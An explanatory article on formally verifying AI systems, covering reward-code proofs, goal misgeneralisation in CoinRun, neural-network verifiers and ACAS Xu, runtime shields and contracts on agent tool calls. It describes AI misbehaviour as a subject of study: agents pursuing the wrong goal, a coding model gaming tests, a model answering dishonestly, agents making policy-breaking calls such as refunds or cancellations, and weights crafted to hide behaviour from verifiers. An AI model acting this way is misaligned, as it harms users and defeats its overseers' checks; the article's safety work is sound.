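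A programmer who implements the wrong reinforcement learning method by mistake still gets a program that runs and usually learns something. Textbooks distinguish these methods with backup diagrams, which show the future steps that an update uses. Varshosaz and colleagues gave these diagrams an exact mathematical meaning and wrote an interpreter that calculates the correct update from them. Their test suite generates many cases and compares the program's updates with the interpreter's.

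In mutation testing, the suite caught 90% of the mutants for three-quarters of the learning programs tested. Almost half of all mutants failed generic tests that work for any problem written with the library, so programmers don't have to write those tests themselves.

AI can also suggest what to test. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers general properties a piece of code should have and then looks for inputs that violate them. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which much machine-learning code depends on. The researchers had to check the results extensively by hand before reporting them, presumably because the agent can also infer a property the code was never supposed to have.

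### Proofs for 123 libraries

Reward and training code also depend on older libraries that decompress files, decode images and parse text. Many are written in C or C++, where a program that writes past the end of its memory may corrupt unrelated data. Verifying such libraries used to take experts years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its Frontier Red Team and the company Theorem have used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

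All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Some entry points also contain assertions, for example that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original.

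Such a test is already most of a specification, because its author has decided what the library should accept and what counts as a failure. It lacks only the requirement that the result hold for every input. A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but there are roughly 256^64,000,000 different inputs under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the project turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal property of the compiled program: for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs of this property for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

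The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 for each entry point, which is some 20 times the original length of CompCert. People don't need to read the proofs, because the kernel checks every step, but they do need to read the specifications and the description of the machine.

That machine is a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. Each program runs in a single thread, as one file that contains all the library code it needs. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler. If it had introduced a memory error, the proof would have failed. But most servers and phones have x86 or ARM processors, and compiling the same source code for those produces a different program, which these proofs don't cover.

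Claude also found bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, which relays a report in Interesting Engineering, puts the number in the hundreds and lists several:

- A counter in a decompression program could drop below zero. In unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, 0 − 1 is 4,294,967,295, and the program could then write outside its memory.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, with more than 2 GB of memory in use. Fuzzers mostly use small inputs because they run faster.
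- One program read outside its memory only after a particular sequence of operations on open files.
- The popular XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
- A logic error allowed users to bypass a restriction on loading files.

Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs. Those proofs apply only to the repaired versions, so users don't benefit until they install the repairs. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications that Claude couldn't prove and some previously unpublished components that the proofs rely on. The 239 are therefore only the successes, so they don't give a success rate. Anthropic has invited others to verify the work, but they have had little time to do so since it announced the results on 22 October 2026.

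RBC-Ukraine also reports Anthropic's caution that a verified program can still have bugs, because each proof covers only particular properties, inputs and assumptions. The main property here, that the program won't crash or corrupt its memory, is quite weak. An XML parser that returned an empty document for every file would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test included an assertion about the contents. OpenAI's flipped reward would also satisfy it, because the code ran without crashing. These proofs can cover the software under a reward function, but the reward function needs its own specification.

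### When the proof is about a model of the code

Anthropic and Theorem's proofs are about the compiled programs. It is often easier to have an AI read the source code, write a formal model of it and prove things about the model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling systems whose parts run at the same time. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on which of two operations happens first.

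Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they object to treating a run like this as evidence that the rest of the code is correct, because the model is only Claude's interpretation of the code. A developer who tries to reproduce a bug will find out if it exists only in the model. But if the program contains a bug that is missing from the model, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look further.

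Suppose a reward program requests each text's rating from a server and uses 0 if the server doesn't respond in time. The AI leaves timeouts out of its model of the program, as they may seem minor, and proves that better-rated text always gets the higher reward. In the real program, text A is rated −1, and the server times out on text B, which would have been rated −2. After a penalty of 0.5 is subtracted from each, A gets −1.5 and B gets −0.5. If very long texts often cause timeouts, training will favour bad texts that are very long.

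SysMoBench tests how well AI models write TLA+ specifications that match the code of real systems. According to Tolmach and Klaus, leading models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the actual system. When the benchmark's developers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep several computers in agreement, it essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

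Another model, of the coordination service ZooKeeper, stored the votes in an election as a set. The real code stores one vote per server and overwrites it when the server changes its vote. Suppose that in a simplified election with three servers, A and B vote for server 1, and then A switches to server 3. The real code now counts one vote for each candidate. The model's set still contains A's old vote, so server 1 has two votes and wins. A proof about who can win the election in this model therefore doesn't apply to the real code.

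### Connecting a model to its program

A program, rather than a language model, can do the translation. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, by Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification, describes using Charon and Aeneas to convert Rust code into Lean automatically. When these tools can't handle a feature, engineers model that fragment by hand and add compile-time checks that tie the model to the original code. AI systems then write many of the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them. A translator can have bugs, but fixing a faulty rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it, whereas correcting an AI-written model fixes only that model. Engineers can even prove a translator correct, as CompCert's developers did. Runtime Verification sells verification services, so it's not surprising that Tolmach and Klaus favour this approach, but their argument for it is still good.

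For a complicated system, a deliberately simplified model may be more useful than a line-by-line translation. A refinement proof can then connect the two. The engineer chooses a function f that turns each state of the program into a state of the model, and proves two things:

- The program's starting state maps to a starting state of the model.
- Whenever the program moves from state s to state s′, the model either allows a step from f(s) to f(s′) or f(s) and f(s′) are the same.

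By induction, every run of the program corresponds to a run of the model, so an invariant of the model also holds for the program. The second condition lets a program step leave the model's state unchanged because a program may take hundreds of small steps to do what the model does in one. TLA+ builds this into its models, which have the form Init ∧ □[Next]. Init describes the starting states, □ means "always", and the brackets mean that each step either follows the rule Next or leaves the variables unchanged. Proving that something eventually happens takes an additional argument, because a program that hangs forever also leaves the variables unchanged.

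Refinement proofs give strong guarantees but take a lot of work. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, the core of an operating system. Experts spent years proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what its specification requires.

Running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results takes much less work than a proof. Runtime Verification used this method to compare some C code with a Rust rewrite. After its engineers fixed one mistake in the rewrite, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 runs, which covered 93% of the possible jumps between pieces of code. This agreement doesn't prove that the versions always match, because a difference that affects one random input in a million would have only about a 5% chance of showing up in 54,019 random inputs.

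The comparison also exposed a defect in the original C. The code calculates an image buffer's size as bits per pixel × width × height / 8, using 32-bit integers. For a 10,000 by 10,000 image at 32 bits per pixel, the product is 3.2 billion, which wraps around to about −1.1 billion. The engineers noticed the problem because their test had compiled the C without a setting that the Linux kernel uses, so the compiler handled the overflow differently. Such tests should normally use the same settings as the real program, although the mistake was useful here.

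Microsoft uses another method, trace validation, for its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), the software behind a tamper-proof ledger service. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* why a complete proof was impractical. CCF had 63,000 lines of C++, and its developers merged an average of 16 changes a week and released a new version about every 11 days. Its protocol started as Raft but had changed so much that existing proofs about Raft no longer applied.

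The team wrote a TLA+ model of the protocol and used a model checker to look for violations of properties such as "no two computers ever apply different entries at the same position in the log". To connect the model to the code, they record what the program does during tests and check whether the model allows that sequence of events. If it doesn't, either the code or the model is wrong, and a developer has to find out which. These checks run automatically as the code changes, so the model can't become outdated unnoticed.

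Trace validation would probably have caught the etcd mistake. A CCF leader, for example, steps down if it hasn't heard from a majority of the other computers for some time. The original Raft protocol has no such rule, so a model copied from the Raft paper would have no matching step, and the recorded run would fail the check. Howard and colleagues found six subtle bugs in CCF's design and code before any could affect customers. But trace validation examines only runs that happen in testing, so code that no test reaches can still differ from the model.

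### What a correct reward function leaves open

If OpenAI's engineers had proved the property about ratings for the compiled reward code, the proof would have treated the reward model's rating as an arbitrary number. The property would therefore hold however good or bad the ratings were.

The same sign error could therefore occur one step earlier, in the program that loads the labellers' choices. If that program swaps "preferred" and "rejected", the reward model learns to rate bad text highly, and the reward code correctly passes on those ratings. A proof about the reward formula can't catch this, but an end-to-end test can if someone feeds in a few texts whose ranking is obvious and checks the final rewards.

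A reward model can also misjudge unusual text even when its training data is right. Suppose it gives a rating of 9 to a meaningless string with a drift of 20. With a weight of 0.1, the string's reward is 9 − 2 = 7, compared with 1.5 for the good text in the table. The code satisfies both properties, because the string has the higher rating and the code subtracts the full penalty for its drift. Increasing the weight would help with this string, but no weight guarantees that the reward model correctly rates all the text the penalty still allows. Nor can anyone simply prove that the reward model rates better text higher, because "better text" has no formal definition.

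A reward that accurately predicts what labellers prefer may still be the wrong reward. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise articles, using 60,000 human comparisons and code without the sign error. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers rated its summaries very highly, but the researchers suspected that the labellers were relying on simple rules of thumb. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a busy labeller can check that quickly, but must read the whole article to judge whether a summary has left out something important.

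## Verifying the behaviour of a trained network

Even when the reward function is correct and the code computes it correctly, the trained system can pursue a different goal. The best-known demonstration uses a simple video game.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play the game from the pixels on the screen in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the trained agent reached it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

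Unlike in the boat race, the reward here was sound, because the policy that maximises it does what was intended and collects the coin wherever it is. But in the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" both earned 10 every time, so the agent got the same reward for either. It learned the second, apparently because that is easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, whereas an agent whose capabilities fail dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new levels: that it is acting to maximise some reward, or that it is following a policy that nobody optimised for anything. The agent has misgeneralised if it earns little of the intended reward and the first explanation makes its behaviour more probable.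 They consider this more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach much worse states than an incompetent one.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. That would be 2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000, the size used in *CoinRun* (2023). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in testing.

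Knowing what to vary is difficult. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had deliberately kept the coin by the wall during training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, so only the designer could say whether that was a mistake. In a third experiment, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

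*CoinRun* reports that its training method fixes the problem by having the agent keep learning in the changed levels without any reward there. This is useful if the designer already has examples of the new situation, but designers often don't.

The same ambiguity can arise with a language model. Suppose a coding assistant is rewarded in training when a program passes its tests, and every test is correct. The goals "fix the program" and "make the tests pass" then earn the same reward, so the rewards can't be used to tell which goal the model learned. The two goals call for different behaviour once a user has a faulty test.

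A proof about the reward code cannot detect this kind of fault, because the reward code is correct. Finding it requires examining the trained network.

### Proving a bound on a tiny network

Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function such as the ReLU, written relu(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, both between 0 and 1, and the output

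y = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that needs the least computation is to calculate the range of each part in turn. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. Since the upper bound is above 1.5, the calculation doesn't prove the specification. It doesn't disprove it either, because it treats the two ReLUs as independent and so allows both to equal 1 at once, which is impossible because a and b can't each be greater than the other.

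Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this.

- If a ≥ b, the first ReLU equals a − b and the second equals 0, so y = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If a < b, the first ReLU equals 0 and the second equals b − a, so y = b − a, which is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y is at most 1 and the specification holds. Within each case, the network reduces to linear arithmetic without ReLUs, and solvers handle linear arithmetic well.

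But n ReLUs can produce 2^n cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem with *Reluplex*, an SMT solver for neural networks. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times.

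For a network with 300 ReLUs, splitting every one would give about 2 × 10^90 cases. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of them often tightened the bounds enough to settle the rest. They also gave eight simple questions about such networks to general-purpose solvers, with four hours for each. The best solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. But they also proved that the problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time on some inputs.

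Newer tools mostly combine splitting with a better way of calculating bounds. Instead of a plain range, they keep a straight line above each ReLU and another below it. When x lies between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2. In the example, this gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

This proves the claim without splitting, because a and b cancel out. A line records how each value depends on the inputs, which a plain range doesn't. The lower line can be αx for any α between 0 and 1, so a tool can search for the α that gives the tightest result without invalidating the proof.

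Lines still leave slack. When a = b, both ReLUs equal 0, but the upper line allows 0.5 for each. The slack accumulates over many layers. If the bound becomes too loose, the tool uses a method called branch and bound, which splits a ReLU or a range of inputs and recalculates the lines for each part.

### How far the tools have got

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner of the main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The organisers recorded no wrong verdicts for Vibecheck in that track.

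The largest network in the competition's 2026 benchmarks was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Dolcetti and colleagues give a much lower upper limit for the competition's networks, a few million parameters. Language models with hundreds of billions of parameters are still over a thousand times larger than VGGNet-16.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, however. Some of the properties for VGGNet-16 let only a single pixel change. A much harder benchmark used two vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models but only about 70,000 parameters each. On these, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200, and the organisers gave it full marks because nobody had produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed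 most of the images with known counterexamples, so a false report of a proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which makes its result here hard to trust.

Most of the image properties concern local robustness, which requires the network to give a picture the same label when every pixel changes by up to some small amount ε. A proof covers every combination of such changes, but not a tilted camera or a different picture, and it doesn't show that the original label was right.

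Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One competition benchmark includes a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classifies 57% of unaltered test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN can prove that it stays correct on only 35% when pixel values change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range (about 3%). For a similar network and changes of up to 2/255, the figures are 84% and 66%.

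### Collision advice for aircraft

The best-studied example comes from ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. One version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed) and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

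Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, some of them on most of the 45 networks.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder about 56,000 feet away or more, and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" doesn't get the worst score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
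| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, approaching head-on | Anything except "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample |

Property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computing. In the 2026 competition, which checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, three tools solved all 186 tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. They found that the property held in 139 tasks and failed in 47.

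The two failures in the 2017 table had different causes. For property 8, the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may rank another turn above "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away. Their decision treats property 2 as a wrong specification. That may well be right, but dropping a requirement that has just failed needs a second person's approval, like any other weakening of a specification.

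### What the network's properties leave out

Property 3 does little to prevent head-on collisions, though it sounds as if it would. It applies only when the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or faster. From 1,800 feet apart, they meet in less than a second. Even if the drone immediately starts the strongest turn available, 3 degrees per second, it will have moved only about 22 feet to the side when they meet.

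The networks therefore satisfy Property 3, but that protects nobody unless they also gave good advice earlier, from further away. The property also doesn't specify which way to turn, so a network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would satisfy it, even though the drone would fly more or less straight ahead.

These properties concern a single output for a single set of inputs. Safety depends on the closed loop, in which the aircraft turns in response to an advisory, the turn changes the next inputs, and those inputs produce the next advisory. Proving anything about the loop also requires a model of how both aircraft move.

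Such a model gives a geometric condition for safe advice. Suppose the two aircraft must pass at least 500 feet apart, both fly at the lowest speeds in property 3, and the intruder flies straight. After t seconds of turning at a rate ω, the drone has moved sideways by (v/ω)(1 − cos ωt), where v is its speed. With v = 980 feet per second and ω = 3 degrees per second, this distance reaches 500 feet after about 4.4 seconds. In that time, the two aircraft close a gap of about 8,500 feet, so a strong turn must start while they are at least that far apart.

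An engineer can compare this condition with the lookup table, entry by entry. If the table allows "clear of conflict" until the aircraft are 8,000 feet apart, the geometry provides a counterexample. Such cases can exist because ACAS X, the family of systems to which ACAS Xu belongs, gets its advice from optimisation. According to Katz and colleagues, the optimisation aims to make collisions less likely while avoiding unnecessary alerts. The compromise that works best on average can still include bad advice in a few rare states. The condition can also be at fault, because if it assumes the worst about the intruder, it may reject advice that any sensible pilot would accept.

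Checking the networks against the table can't show that they are safe, because a network that reproduces the table perfectly also reproduces any unsafe entries. Simulating the loop helps, and developers had already simulated 1.5 million encounters, but Katz and colleagues note that no number of simulations can rule out a fault somewhere in a continuous range of inputs.

### Shielding the actions

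An engineer can also leave the network unverified and put a shield between it and the motors, which is a runtime monitor that replaces any action that could lead to a violation. The proof then covers the shield and a model of the environment, so the network can be any size.

The hospital cart moves along a corridor divided into squares, with a fixed obstacle ahead. At each step it chooses a speed of 0, 1 or 2 squares per step, within 1 of its previous speed, and moves that many squares. The engineer starts with every state in which the cart hasn't crashed and removes any state from which every allowed action leads to a crash or to a state already removed, repeating this until there are no more states to remove. Here that removes only the state in which the cart has a speed of 2 and no free squares ahead, because the cart can only slow to 1 and will crash.

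The shield allows an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states. Suppose the cart is moving at speed 1 with two free squares ahead, and the network chooses speed 2. The cart would end the next step just short of the obstacle without crashing, but it would be in the state that the engineer removed, so the shield substitutes speed 1. The shield allows speed 2 only with at least three free squares ahead. Every remaining state has at least one action that leads to a remaining state, so being in a remaining state is an invariant, and the cart can never crash under this rule.

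The shield depends only on the distance to the obstacle and how quickly the cart can slow down, not on the rest of the hospital, the network's weights or the reward. If the floor is wet and the brakes take an extra step to work, the proof no longer applies because the model of the environment is wrong. A model can also be so cautious that no shield exists. If it allows people to walk into a stationary cart, and the specification counts that as a collision, the process removes every state. The engineer then has to change the specification, perhaps by counting only collisions in which the cart is moving.

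Shields work for requirements that an agent never do something, because a bad action can be identified before the agent takes it. They do much less to make the agent pursue the intended goal. A shield could keep the CoinRun agent out of the lava, but the agent would still run past the coin.

There is also a choice about when to install the shield. If the cart has a shield during training, it can explore without crashing, but it may learn to choose full speed everywhere and rely on the shield to slow it down. Such a network would be dangerous if someone later removed the shield or if the distance sensor failed. Engineers can reduce this problem with a small penalty each time the shield intervenes. (An AI agent's tool calls can go through a similar filter.)

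### Proofs that rounding breaks

Most network verifiers model the network in real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose part of a network adds 16,777,216 to its input x, applies a ReLU and then subtracts 16,777,216. In real arithmetic the output is x, so a verifier can prove that whenever x is between 0.6 and 1, the output is at least 0.5.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The sum of 16,777,216 and any number from 0.6 to 1 therefore rounds to 16,777,216, and the output is 0. The proof is valid in real arithmetic, but the program violates the property for every input the proof covers, so if the output controlled the cart's brakes, they would never engage.

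Ordinary training rarely produces such large weights, but a supplier could insert them to hide a behaviour from a verifier. Smaller errors matter when a property holds only by a small margin. The result can also depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers, so the same weights may give slightly different outputs on different machines.

Verifiers make rounding errors of their own when they use floating-point arithmetic, which is faster than exact arithmetic. Reluplex may need millions of steps for one large network, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if it was too large. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the answers but doesn't guarantee they are correct.

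Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. In earlier competitions, judges accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property. Ladner and colleagues explain that the judges could therefore accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software and required its inputs to meet the specification exactly. If the output fell short of violating the property by 0.0001 or less, the tool still received its points, but the organisers didn't penalise other tools that claimed a proof.

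A verifier can keep its own rounding errors from invalidating a proof by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the proof to cover the deployed network as well, the verifier also needs a bound on that network's rounding error and must prove the property with a margin at least as large as that bound. In the example above, the error is as large as the input, so no such proof would succeed.

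### What to prove about a language model

The lack of a suitable specification is at least as serious an obstacle to verifying a large language model as the model's size. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that robustness can be adapted to text-generating models by requiring similar outputs for similar inputs. But this is rarely the property people care about most.

Honesty can't be specified as a property of a model's inputs and outputs, because whether a statement is honest depends on what the speaker believes. Two models could give the same answer to every question, including the false answer that a certain bridge is safe. One has learned something false about the bridge, while the other represents the bridge internally as unsafe but still answers that it is safe. Any property defined over inputs and outputs holds for both models or for neither, so it can't distinguish the mistaken model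 from the dishonest one. Truthfulness can be defined over inputs and outputs, but specifying it would require a formal definition of the true answer to every question.

Researchers can make progress on narrower questions. One competition benchmark, safeNLP, covers two tasks, one of which is recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, which a chatbot must do before it can answer honestly. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. For each sentence, the benchmark includes the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the lists for a set of generated paraphrases and misspellings. It tests whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Across both tasks, the network classified every point correctly in 418 boxes and misclassified at least one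 point in the other 662.

Neither number translates easily into a statement about sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would turn into that point. A user may also find a wording that falls outside every box. The proof covers only the small network, not the language model that turns words into numbers.

Work on larger models has begun. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, *ZonoGPT*, that develops a way to calculate bounds for large GPT models. Even a perfect tool of this kind would still need a property to check.

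### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Some researchers hope to shorten proofs about a network's behaviour by using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. If they identify the algorithm correctly, a proof can follow its structure instead of treating the network as an arbitrary formula.

Suppose a network reads five whole numbers from 0 to 99 and should output the largest. Proving that it always works by running it on every input would take 100^5, or ten billion, runs. Now suppose an interpretability researcher finds that the network outputs a weighted average of the five numbers, rounded to the nearest whole number. Each number's weight depends only on that number, and larger numbers get much larger weights.

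The average is below the largest number only because it includes the other four. For each pair of different numbers, let r be the smaller number's weight divided by the larger number's weight, and d the difference between the two numbers. Each of the other four lowers the average by at most r × d for its pair with the largest number. If r × d is at most 0.12 for every pair, the total error is at most 0.48, and rounding gives the right answer. There are 4,950 pairs, so the proof needs 4,950 checks instead of ten billion.

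The proof also tests the explanation. A cruder proof would use only the largest r and the largest d. If the weight for 57 is a tenth of the weight for 58, it must allow for an error of up to 28 (4/14 of 99), even though confusing 57 with 58 can lower the average by less than 0.3. A researcher who understands the network better can therefore prove a tighter bound with the same amount of checking, and if a researcher has misunderstood the network, the proof will probably fail.

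Real networks are harder to verify because they have parts that nobody can explain. Suppose the network's output also includes 1,000 small terms that look like noise, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they behave like independent random numbers, they mostly cancel out and typically shift the output by about 0.2. But a proof has to account for the possibility that some input gives them all the same sign, which could shift the output by as much as 10. To rule that out, the researcher has to explain the noise as well or go back to checking inputs one by one.

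## Specifying and checking an AI agent's tool calls

A language model's text has no effect on the world until an ordinary program acts on it, so engineers can check the text first. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, and the natural place to check its text is the tool call.

Many tools do little checking of their own. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes how a tool may run any well-formed call, including one that the company's policy forbids. The agent then appears to have completed its task, but it may have cancelled a booking that it should have left alone. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often forbidden calls run in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. A model with 26 billion parameters acted as an airline's agent, with the policy in its instructions. Of its calls that changed anything, 66.3% broke the policy,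 or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the rule about asking customers for confirmation.

### Types, contracts and rules over the whole task

A tool's schema lists its arguments and their types, so it can reject a refund amount written as the word "fifty" but not a refund of 50,000 that is too large. A contract adds conditions on the values. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. For example, a payment tool's contract may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number.

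*LEANGUARD* (2026) has contracts for 199 tools and lists each tool's effects, such as reading a record or placing a trade. The agent can make a call only if it holds a grant for every effect. Sensitive changes also need an independent review and a fresh confirmation that works only once.

A contract covers one call at a time, so it can't require an agent to check a booking before cancelling it. For that, He and colleagues write rules over the trace, the list of calls with their arguments and results. In slightly simplified notation, one of their airline rules is

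∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true

This means that every cancellation (c) must come after a call (c′) that confirmed that no flight on the same booking had flown. Without the condition on the booking, an agent could check one booking and cancel another, and without the condition on the result, it could run the check and ignore the answer.

Other rules concern where a value came from. For instance, a refund amount must depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same booking. Soteria tracks this by labelling each variable with the tools whose outputs contributed to it. A constant the model made up has no labels, so the rule rejects it. However, the rule checks only that the amount depends on the lookup, so it would accept a refund calculated as ten times the price.

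*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses rules in temporal logic, extended so that a rule can apply to every value of a given kind in the trace, such as every file the agent has opened. Its rule G(search → F cite) requires the agent to follow every search with a citation at some point.

### Two refunds of 60

Suppose a customer paid 100 for an order, and the shop's policy is to refund at most the price paid. An engineer gives the refund tool the precondition 0 < a ≤ P, where a is the amount and P is the price. The agent refunds 60 because the parcel was late and, a week later, another 60 because the box was damaged. Both calls satisfy the precondition, but the customer has received 120.

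The policy limits a total, so the specification needs a variable for that total. Let R be the amount refunded so far on the order. It starts at 0 and becomes R + a after a refund of a. The policy is the invariant R ≤ P, and the precondition that maintains it is 0 < a and R + a ≤ P.

| Call | R before the call | Original check: a ≤ 100 | Repaired check: R + a ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 60 | 0 | Passes (60) | Passes (60) |
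| Refund 60 | 60 | Passes (60) | Fails (120) |

An SMT solver can find this gap before the shop deploys the agent. The engineer describes a short run of calls as a set of constraints and has the solver look for a violation. *MANTRA* (2026) uses the solver Z3 in much this way. If step i calls a tool, the tool's precondition must hold at step i, and its postcondition constrains step i + 1. For two refunds under the original contract, the constraints are:

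- R₀ = 0, R₁ = R₀ + a₁ and R₂ = R₁ + a₂
- 0 < a₁ ≤ P and 0 < a₂ ≤ P
- R₂ > P

The solver can return P = 100 and a₁ = a₂ = 60 as a counterexample. With only one refund it finds none, because R₁ equals a₁, which can't exceed P. An engineer who checked only single calls would therefore conclude that the contract was fine.

Induction covers every run of the repaired contract, however long, whereas checking longer runs would always leave some unchecked. The invariant, R ≤ P, holds at the start because 0 ≤ P. The solver then searches for values with R ≤ P, 0 < a and R + a ≤ P for which the new total exceeds P. None exist, because the new total is R + a, so no sequence of refunds can add up to more than the price.

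This proof assumes that the system checks and updates R in one indivisible step. If the agent sends both refunds at once and both checks read R = 0 before either refund updates it, both refunds will pass. The proof also assumes that R comes from the shop's records, not from the model's recollection of the conversation. Yu and colleagues build in this precaution by relying only on tool results and the user's messages.

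Published rules can have the same gap. He and colleagues list 24 rules for the airline, four of them about compensation certificates, but none limits how many certificates an agent may send for one flight. The policy also gives 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one, but the printed formulas allow either amount in either case, so an agent could pay double for a delay. He and colleagues had gone through the policy clause by clause to make sure that each enforceable rule about changes had a formula, but that kind of review catches missing formulas more easily than weak ones.

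### Checking the plan before it runs

Soteria's agent writes a plan before it calls any tools. The plan is a small program whose branches depend on what the tools return. The Dafny verifier checks that every call meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the rules.

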